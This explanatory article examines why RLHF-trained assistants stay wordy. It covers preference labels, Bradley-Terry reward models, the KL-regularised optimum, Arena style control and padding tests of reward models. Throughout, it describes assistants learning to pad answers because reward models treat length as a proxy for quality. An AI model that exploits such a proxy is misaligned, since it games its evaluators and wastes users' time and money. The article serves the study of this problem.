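# Length bias in reward models and why AI assistants stay wordy when asked to be brief

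## How preference training works and what verbosity means

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing of value. Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. If the judge favours longer answers because of their length, the assistant can learn to write unnecessarily long answers.

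Users see the result even in answers to simple questions. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked four assistants, "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, replied only "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all much newer, also named Jupiter but added more. DeepSeek included a list of facts, such as the Great Red Spot, and a closing sentence calling Jupiter the king of the planets. The added information was correct, but the user hadn't asked for it. Extra text takes time to read and costs money, since companies that sell access to these models usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word.

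### From text predictor to assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and carries on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if copying out a quiz.

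Supervised fine-tuning fixes this. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to predict the tokens of that answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose three training stages became the standard recipe. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, and the example answers were short. For prompts that the contractors had written themselves, half of the answers were 18 tokens or fewer. Tülu 3, a later and openly documented recipe that Lambert helped to build, uses about a million examples, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o. A new assistant can learn those models' typical answer lengths before anyone has compared two of its own answers.

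Imitation is limited, though, because each example shows one acceptable answer but not which other answers would have been worse. If every example of a planet question came with a one-word reply, the model would learn to give one-word replies, but it wouldn't learn whether a paragraph is worse, or by how much.

### Turning choices into scores

Each example in preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any single label is a noisy guide to quality, and most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost.

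Developers then fit a reward model to these labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. In construction it is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a score in place of the next token. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

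P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Suppose the reward model gives the paragraph about Jupiter a score of 1.5 and the bare word "Jupiter" a score of 1.0. The gap is 0.5, so the formula gives a 62% chance that a labeller prefers the paragraph. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%.

Training works in the other direction, starting from the known labels and finding the scores that make them most probable. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. If the paragraph's score is 0.5 higher, the loss is 0.47 when the labeller picks the paragraph and 0.97 when the labeller picks the single word, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. If 62 of every 100 labellers picked the paragraph, the best-fitting gap would be about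 0.5.

A reward model's prediction of which of two answers people will prefer depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the same question would change no prediction, so a score of 1.5 doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good.

The labels also don't record why a labeller preferred an answer. One labeller may choose the paragraph because the diameter was interesting, another because it looked more careful, and a third out of a vague sense that more is better, but all three choices produce the same label. The reward model has to find features of the text that predict the labels, and length is an easy one to find. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward scores tracked length closely, though they allowed that length can be a legitimate thing to reward where longer answers are more informative.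 Length becomes a problem when it works as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for quality and that a model can increase without improving quality.

InstructGPT illustrates how preference training can produce longer answers than developers intend. In the instructions for the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers that a helpful answer avoids being "overly long or rambling", yet the finished model still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it discussed the weight of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and several other unpredictable factors before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this was partly because they had asked labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty, and the reward model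 had learned to favour hedging. If they were right, answers could grow longer without labellers preferring length, because hedging takes extra words.

### Training against the score

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels. Because the reward model gives one score to the whole answer, a high score for the paragraph about Jupiter does not distinguish the sentence that earned it from the conversion of the diameter into miles.

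Left alone, this process would chase the reward wherever it led, including into strange text that the reward model had never seen and scored badly by mistake. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The policy is trained to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It equals zero when the policy hasn't changed. A larger β gives this penalty more weight relative to the reward, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

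This trade-off has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it as follows, for any given prompt:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore reweights the starting model's possible answers, and the weight grows exponentially with the reward.

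The Jupiter question shows how large this effect can be. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the starting model gives the single word 80% of the time and the paragraph 20% of the time. The paragraph's reward is still 0.5 higher. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the paragraph 29% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes the paragraph 97% of the time, even though the paragraph would be preferred in only 62 of 100 comparisons.

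Those values of β are illustrative, and β means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore still produce different assistants if one spreads its scores more widely. Real training runs also stop after a limited number of steps and may not reach the optimum. The formula indicates which way training pushes and roughly how hard, but it doesn't predict how any particular assistant will behave.

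Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the gap in reward between two answers in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to them. Developers put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without reinforcement learning.

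Preference training is now one part of a longer process. In the September 2026 revision of his textbook, Lambert describes recipes that add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and others that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. These stages can affect length too, but a simple correctness check would pass both "Jupiter" and the paragraph about Jupiter, so it favors neither. A preference for longer text enters training most directly through comparisons between acceptable answers.

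### Four things that "too long" can mean

Length is a count of characters, words or tokens. The count alone doesn't show whether a response is too long, because that depends on the request. Four hundred characters is a lot for naming a planet but very little for explaining how to change a tyre.

Excess length is the text beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. Borisov and colleagues measure it as

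excess length = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The shortest sufficient answer to the planet question is "Jupiter", which has seven characters, so a 400-character paragraph has an excess of 393. To set these baselines, Borisov and colleagues shortened each reference answer until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped questions on which reviewers kept disagreeing, and they didn't count formatting symbols.

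This standard is strict. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50 characters, an excess of 43, but few people would call it wordy. Lambert's own example of what a properly tuned model should say about France is also a full sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." So a small excess is weak evidence of a fault. The measure also works only for questions where people can agree on the shortest sufficient answer, such as the name of a planet, and they mostly can't agree on one for career advice.

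Default verbosity is the excess length an assistant produces when the user has said nothing about length. Borisov and colleagues measured this using factual questions sent without standing instructions from a developer. The extra length can be a defensible guess about what the user wants, since some people who ask which planet is largest would also like to know how large it is.

Residual verbosity is the excess length that remains after a user asks for brevity, with an instruction such as "be concise" or "use at most ten words". Suppose a question needs only the answer "Jupiter", and an assistant responds with a 400-character paragraph by default and a 50-character sentence when the user adds "be brief". The assistant has cut its answer by 88%, but the shorter answer is still about seven times as long as necessary. A study that reports only the reduction will make the assistant look far more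 obedient than one that reports only the remaining excess. An assistant that writes long answers by default has no residual verbosity if it answers just "Jupiter" when asked to be brief.

All of these concern the visible answer. Many current models first write out reasoning, which the user sees separately or not at all. A model could write several hundred tokens of reasoning and then reply "Jupiter". Borisov and colleagues exclude this reasoning wherever the provider reports it separately. That is the right choice here, because a person who asks for a brief answer usually wants less to read.

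### Misreading or contrary pressure

If a user asks an assistant to name the largest planet and "be brief" but gets three sentences, has the assistant misunderstood the request, or has its training made it favor longer answers?

A model could easily misread a request to be brief, because "brief" doesn't specify a length and three sentences are brief compared with the paragraph it would otherwise have written. The reward could also push the model toward longer answers despite the request. The request is part of the prompt, so a reward model can in principle score short answers higher when the user asks for brevity. Whether it learns to do so depends on the comparisons it is trained on. In the InstructGPT data, labellers marked 26% of the reward model's training prompts as containing some explicit constraint other than a safety one, but that category is much wider than length. If the reward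 model still scores longer answers higher when the user asks for a short one, training moves the policy away from what the user wanted, however clear the request.

Under the formula for the optimum, a model can also stay wordy if the starting model rarely writes the short answer. Suppose the starting model gives a one-word answer only 1% of the time, even when told to "be brief", and the reward now favours that answer by 0.5. With β at 0.5, training raises its share to only 2.7%. The user still almost always gets the long answer, even though the reward favours the short one and nobody has misread anything.

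The explanations call for different remedies. An exact limit, such as "answer in one word", should largely fix wordiness caused by misreading the request. It should help much less when the cause is a reward that favours length or a starting model that rarely stops early.

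## Whether human raters prefer longer answers

Human raters choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one, but the margin is modest in most datasets. Their reasons are harder to establish because the labels don't include them.

### How often the longer answer wins

A simple test is to count how often the longer answer in a preference dataset is the preferred one. If length had nothing to do with preference, this would happen half the time. Singhal and colleagues ran this test on three datasets. WebGPT, from an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, has about 19,600 comparisons with human labels. The Stack dataset pairs answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange websites and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains no human choices. A language model wrote its answers, and the dispreferred ones came from prompts with additions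 such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

Two other human datasets give similar figures. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a subset of Anthropic's HH data, a collection of human choices between chatbot replies. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, uses 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked several replies to the same prompt. Each pair consists of the top-ranked reply, treated as the preferred one, and the runner-up. The preferred reply was longer in 1,894 pairs, shorter in 1,083, and within ten words of the runner-up in the remaining 223.

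| Dataset | Where the preference comes from | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human labels | 55.7% |
| Anthropic HH subset | Human labels | 58% |
| OpenAssistant sample | Human rankings | 59.2% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Instructions to a model | 63.1% |

The OpenAssistant figure counts near ties against the longer answer, which won 64% of the time when they were excluded. So in the three datasets with human labels or rankings, the longer answer wins between 56% and 64% of pairs. That is too consistent to be chance in samples of this size, but length alone is a poor description of what raters want, since the longer answer doesn't win in more than a third of pairs.

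The other two rows need more caution. Stack Exchange users don't usually compare two answers side by side when they vote. Early answers have more time to collect votes, and people who know a subject well may write more about it. The RLCD figure shows that a model writes more when told to be helpful than when told not to be. RLCD has the highest share of the five, so developers who train on this kind of synthetic data can introduce a preference for length even without human raters.

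These shares also treat an answer that is a few words longer in the same way as one that is three times as long.

### Votes on live assistants

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users usually preferred the longer of two replies when the difference in length was large. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a chat application in which users occasionally see two replies to their latest message, without the models' names. They can prefer either reply or call both good or both bad. A reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties presumably make up most of the remaining 13%.

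A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, and models that write at such different lengths probably differ in other ways too. The best-known attempt to separate length from the rest comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that links reward scores to choices, except that each model has a single strength rating in place of a score for every answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, added four measures of style to the formula:

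P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))]

Each β measures a model's strength. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in token count, headers, bold text and lists. The γ terms, estimated from the votes, show how much each difference counts. LMSYS calculated each difference as (A − B) / (A + B) and then put all four on a common scale. Dividing by the sum gives 20 extra tokens less weight in a long answer, where they are hardly visible. The ratio is 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

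Length had a coefficient of 0.249, much higher than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two models are equally strong and format their answers alike, an answer that is one unit longer on the common length scale has a 56% chance of winning. A one-unit advantage in lists instead gives a 51% chance.

The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression. Leaving out formatting instead barely changed the length coefficient, which was 0.267. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists.

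Controlling for style changed the leaderboard. The table gives the overall rank of five models under each version of the formula.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell nine places once the ranking controlled for length. Claude 3 Opus rose only two places with that control and gained more from the control for formatting. A year later, Scale AI saw a similar reshuffle among newer models when it controlled for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from second to share first place.

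Style control is still in use. The Arena project became a company, LMArena, which has published the code for its leaderboards, including the code for style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made the formula without style control the default for its search leaderboard, because style affects votes on search answers differently, which implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two similar terms, one for a bias towards the answer on the left and one for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

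Arena's voters may also care less about length than some LLM judges, the language models that developers use in place of human raters. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that removing the effect of length from one judge's choices raised its correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Shortcut or substance

Zhao and colleagues write that human raters "disproportionately favor longer outputs" and list this among the flaws of human preference data. On this view, raters are hurried or unsure and use length as a shortcut. The opposing view is that longer answers often contain more of what people want, such as an extra example, an important caveat or the steps behind a conclusion. If so, the raters are doing their job properly, and removing the preference would make the assistant worse.

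The percentage of pairs in which raters choose the longer answer isn't enough to tell whether they prefer length itself or usefulness. In one hypothetical dataset, raters always choose the more useful answer, which is the longer one in 60% of pairs, so the longer answer wins 60% of the time. In another, usefulness is unrelated to length. Raters choose the more useful answer in 80% of pairs, and the longer answer wins half of those, or 40% of all pairs. In the other 20%, they are tired and pick whichever answer is longer, which brings its total to 60% again.

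The two groups would behave differently if a researcher padded a copy of an answer with repetition and asked them to choose between the copy and the original. The first group would have no reason to pick the padded copy more than half the time, and would pick it less often if the padding annoyed them. The second group would still pick it 60% of the time. Experiments that change length and hold content fixed are therefore more useful than another large collection of votes.

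Arena's regression improves on a raw share because its strength ratings account for some models being both better and wordier. It then measures whether a model does better than its rating predicts when its answer is the longer one. But a single model's answers also vary in quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The regression would attribute a resulting win to length. LMSYS calls its analysis observational for this reason and has said it wants to run randomised trials.

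Scale AI's formula includes a term for loading time, and users turned out to favour answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but it also allows that the formula may be missing some other factor. Since few people enjoy waiting, a positive coefficient doesn't show that users like the thing it measures, and a coefficient for length can't be read as a liking for longer answers without further evidence.

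Some evidence suggests that long answers win partly because better models write them. In a personal blog post about 140,000 Arena votes, ascl1u reported that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in contests between evenly matched models. This support is weak because it comes from a blog and because the strength ratings may have come from the same votes. If so, a wordy model that owed its rank to length would be matched against terser models with better content. The two advantages would partly cancel out, and a real preference for length would look smaller than it is.

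Controlling for length can also overcorrect. Useful content takes words, so a formula with a separate term for length may lower the score of a model that explains things well. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, among answers to the same prompt that match on every other measured feature, actual quality doesn't depend on it. They argue that preference data alone can't fully separate spurious features from relevant ones, and they cite earlier work showing that a larger sample doesn't remove the ambiguity. Length is an especially difficult case because it affects quality in several ways at once, as when an added paragraph contains both a useful fact and a lot of filler.

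Separating the effects of length and quality requires either an intervention or an independent measure of quality. Researchers can pad an answer, or shorten it without removing any facts to test whether raters still prefer the longer version. They can also fix the length and vary the content to see how well raters notice quality when length can't guide them. In a related approach, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Because the researchers introduced the flaws themselves, they knew what was wrong with each answer before anyone rated it, unlike voters on a public website.

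Independent fact-checking would also help. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* cites earlier work in which longer responses were more likely to contain inaccuracies, which human evaluators may miss on difficult tasks. A rater who prefers a long answer for its extra facts is responding to content, as the second view holds, but if some of those facts are false, the label still rewards a worse answer.

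In the evidence so far, human raters prefer longer answers, even after controlling for which model wrote them. Some of this preference probably comes from useful content, since many questions need an explanation. But vote counts and regressions don't show how much, so someone designing a reward can't safely assume either that raters are biased or that their preferences should be trusted.

### Short answers to simple questions

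The datasets above are also a poor guide to questions like the one about the largest planet. WebGPT consists of open-ended questions that call for long answers, which average 169 tokens. In the 2025 Arena data, LMArena classed about 37% of prompts as hard and 26% as coding, two categories that can overlap. Scale AI's users ask more everyday questions, and most of their prompts scored three or lower out of five for difficulty. Even there, a 2,000-token gap between answers is unlikely when the user only wants a name or a date.

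Indirect evidence suggests that people consider short answers right for simple questions. The contractors who wrote their own prompts and example answers for InstructGPT kept many of those answers very short. In the system prompt for Claude 3, quoted in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Anthropic told the model to "give concise responses to very simple questions" and to be thorough with complex ones. Raters' votes on answers to simple questions would be stronger evidence, since these examples show only what writers and developers thought suitable.

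In the same work, researchers from Meta and New York University argue that many prompts have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. Raters who compare answers without that context have to guess what length the user wanted, and some of their preference for longer answers may reflect those guesses.

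An average over all prompts can hide this variation. Arena's formula applies the same length coefficient to every prompt on a leaderboard, whether the user asked for a historical date or a business plan. Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts and 35% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are simple factual questions. Overall, the longer answer wins 59% of the time, almost exactly the OpenAssistant figure, even though raters chose the shorter answer 65% of the time on the simple questions.

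## How reward models come to score length

In the datasets compared above, the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of pairs, but reward models trained on such data can follow length much more closely. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained three reward models, one each on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, all starting from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. They used the models to score sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and calculated the correlation between score and length within each set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length, and 0 would mean no such relation. Because each set answers a single prompt, the correlation can't arise merely because some questions need longer answers.

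| Training data | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Always picking the longer answer would be right on 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, less than six percentage points below the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter reward model.

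### How a small skew becomes a strong correlation

WebGPT has the smallest skew of the three datasets but the highest correlation between length and score. Both can be true because the correlation measures how much of the variation in scores lines up with length, not how many points an extra sentence earns. It therefore also depends on what else the reward model has learned.

Suppose a reward model learned only one thing from WebGPT, that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap between a longer and a shorter answer is ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points. Although this preference is faint, the correlation between score and length would be close to 1 because nothing else affects the score.

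More generally, if a score is the sum of a part that rises with length and a part unrelated to length, then

correlation = s_L / √(s_L² + s_O²)

Here s_L and s_O are the standard deviations of the points that come from length and from everything else. If both are 0.2, the correlation is 0.71. If the model gets better at recognising quality and s_O rises to 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.32, although each extra word still adds the same number of points.

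A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length because the model rewards length heavily or because it has learned little else. The low accuracy on WebGPT suggests that the second cause matters a good deal there. Even a small reward for length can then do harm, because the policy has few other ways to raise its score.

### What the reward model learns first

To see how the correlation develops, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers while training each reward model for five passes over its data. After every pass except the first, they recorded how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the other answer's. The average of these gaps is the model's confidence in that pair. A large positive value means the model scores the preferred answer much higher, a large negative value means it scores the other answer much higher, and a value near zero means it has hardly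 learned the pair.

The reward model's confidence in the preferred answer stayed near zero for most pairs. Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by confidence and counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one. That share rose steadily with confidence. The preferred answer was usually longer in pairs the model got confidently right and usually shorter in pairs it got confidently wrong, where it had scored the longer answer higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

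Reward models may learn to score length because it is a clue in almost every pair of answers and always takes the same form. If the longer answer wins in 56 of 100 pairs, the 44 pairs that favour the shorter answer cancel out most of the effect, but a net 12 pairs still consistently train the model to favour length. A factual error may decide only a few of the 100 pairs, and it looks different each time. Recognising it takes knowledge that the reward model may not have, whereas any network that reads the text can detect its length.

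Singhal and colleagues suspect that reward models learn the length bias mostly from a small set of easy pairs. When they trained on RLCD without the pairs whose confidence was near zero, the same pattern returned, so relatively few pairs were enough to produce it. But the easy pairs aren't the whole cause. When they kept only about half of each dataset and trained on low-confidence examples, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy also fell on all three datasets.

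A larger network didn't help much either. Reward models built on LLaMA-2 13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, were only slightly more accurate. Both sizes are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the models developers use now.

The direction of the bias also depends on which quality the labels measure. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's judgements of which answer was less harmful, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Refusals are short and rarely harmful, so brevity helped predict which answer was less harmful.

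### What happened when the data were balanced

If skewed data causes length bias, removing the skew should fix it. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens. If, for example, there were more pairs with the preferred answer 20 tokens longer than with it 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the surplus at random. In the balanced data, length by itself no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

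| Training data | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

The correlation with length nearly disappeared on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. On WebGPT, however, accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length. The Stack Exchange model was still nearly 62% accurate without relying on length, so it must have learned something else about the answers.

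These losses somewhat overstate the harm from removing length as a cue. Balancing discards training data, which would lower accuracy even if length were irrelevant. And if the longer answer is still preferred more often in the test pairs, a reward model that ignores length will score lower on them even if it recognises good answers just as well.

RLCD is harder to explain because the correlation barely moved. The reward model may have learned to reward features that usually accompany length. RLCD's preferred answers came from a model told to be helpful, and helpful answers may contain more explanations and offers of further assistance. A reward model can learn to score those features highly even from pairs perfectly balanced for length. When it then scores new answers, the ones with more explanation will tend to be longer, so its scores will again correlate with length.

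Adding a new kind of comparison to the data worked better than balancing. Singhal and colleagues took answers that had lost their original comparisons and paired each with an answer to a different question, labeling the original loser as the better answer. These pairs train the reward model to favor answers that address the prompt, and they have no particular connection with length. Adding 25% more data of this kind lowered the correlations to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43, while accuracy stayed the same on RLCD and rose slightly on the other two datasets. Much of the original dependence on length therefore did not improve accuracy.

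### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem

Shen, Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023). They trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH data, used it to score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model, and saw a strong upward trend when they plotted the scores against length. The plot appears to combine answers to different prompts, which makes it weaker evidence than a comparison within one prompt. The longer answers may have been to questions that needed them, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't put the scores for different prompts on a common scale.

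Shen and colleagues also explain why a developer might not notice the bias. They treat length as a confounder, a factor related to both the content of an answer and its label. Developers usually check a reward model on pairs held back from the same dataset, where longer answers win as often as they did in training. A model that relies on length can therefore look accurate on these pairs.

The weakness appears during reinforcement learning, when the policy starts to write longer answers than those in the preference data. Some of the added text may be useless, but the reward model was never trained to distinguish useful length from padding in answers that long, and the original test would not have shown whether it could.

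A more direct check is to vary the length of answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this in an appendix for ten public reward models. GPT-4 answered the same questions with no special instruction, with a request for brief answers that kept to the most crucial points, and with a request for comprehensive detail. All ten reward models gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Across the ten models, the averages were 4.1 for detailed answers, 3.2 for answers written without special instruction and 1.2 for concise ones. Each reward model has its own scale, so the unanimous ranking is more informative than these averages.

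In nine of the ten, shortening an answer lowered its score more than lengthening it raised the score. This could be because the shorter answers left out things that people wanted to know. GPT-4's instructions changed the content as well as the length, so the two effects can't be separated using the scores.

Hu and colleagues describe the reward models as having learned a spurious correlation from labelled data in which preferred answers are generally longer. But they also call it an oversimplification to attribute preferences to length alone, and argue that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. As evidence, they report that GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose an answer pasted three times in a row less often than the original. They didn't include repeated answers when they compared the ten reward models, though the same test would have been informative there.

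### Newer reward models can penalise long answers

Length is easier to separate from quality in school mathematics, since a solution can get longer without its answer becoming more or less correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this in *One Bias After Another* to test five public reward models. One is DeBERTa, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023 and which is a later version of one of the ten models that Hu and colleagues scored. The other four are recent, three from the developer Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models led the public leaderboard for the RewardBench 2 benchmark when Fein and colleagues wrote the paper.

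The test uses problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write many solutions, then picked one correct and one incorrect. They told the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length while keeping its answer. The concise correct solutions average 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

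For every problem, each reward model scores the concise correct solution against the incorrect one, then the verbose correct solution against the same incorrect one. The correct solution should win equally often in both comparisons, because the mathematics is the same.

| Reward model | Picks concise correct over incorrect | Picks verbose correct over incorrect | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
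| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

When the correct and incorrect solutions were about the same length, DeBERTa couldn't tell which was correct. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% after Fein and colleagues padded the correct solution, which changed only the number of words. DeBERTa would presumably have picked the incorrect solution just as readily if they had padded that one instead.

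The four newer models have the opposite fault. They recognised correct solutions fairly well at normal length but less accurately when the correct solution was long. The Allen Institute's model's accuracy fell the most. It preferred a wrong solution to a right one in 19% of cases when the right one was concise, and in 44% when it was verbose.

Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the models' developers, who had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since a reader choosing between two correct solutions may well want the shorter one. But a correct solution of 477 words is still better than an incorrect one of 184, and a reward model that scores the incorrect one higher is giving length more weight than correctness.

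The test has some limits. A fairly small language model wrote the verbose solutions, so a few may contain new mistakes or confusing passages, which a good reward model should mark down. Even the concise solutions are 171 words long, far longer than the one-word answer "Jupiter" from the opening example. A reward model that penalises a 477-word solution might still prefer a paragraph about Jupiter to the name alone. Mathematics also has checkable answers, unlike most of what people ask assistants to write.

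### Different measures of the same models

The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. Fein and colleagues also measured how the five models' scores relate to length on more varied material. They pooled all the answers in RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat. They then had each model score 64 answers per prompt, using prompts from AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions for assistants, and problems from GSM8K.

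| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts pooled | AlpacaEval, within one prompt | GSM8K, within one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

The pooled rank correlations are positive for all five models, but within a single prompt, where the reward model has to choose, the correlations for the four newer models are close to zero. The pooled figures alone would suggest that all five favour long answers. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. They used different prompts and answers, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

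The Allen Institute's model lost 25 points of accuracy in the padding test, yet its scores have almost no correlation with length among 64 ordinary solutions to one problem. These results are compatible because a reward model can be neutral towards ordinary variation in length and still give obvious padding lower scores. Ordinary solutions differ in length for many reasons, and a longer one may include a step that a shorter one skips. The verbose rewrites are long because a model was used to pad them.

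Fein and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell verbose correct solutions from concise ones, using only the activations from which the reward model computes its score. The classifier ranked a verbose solution above a concise one at least 99.6% of the time for the four newer models and 84% of the time for DeBERTa. The newer models therefore still encoded length despite the curated data, but training had changed how it affected the score.

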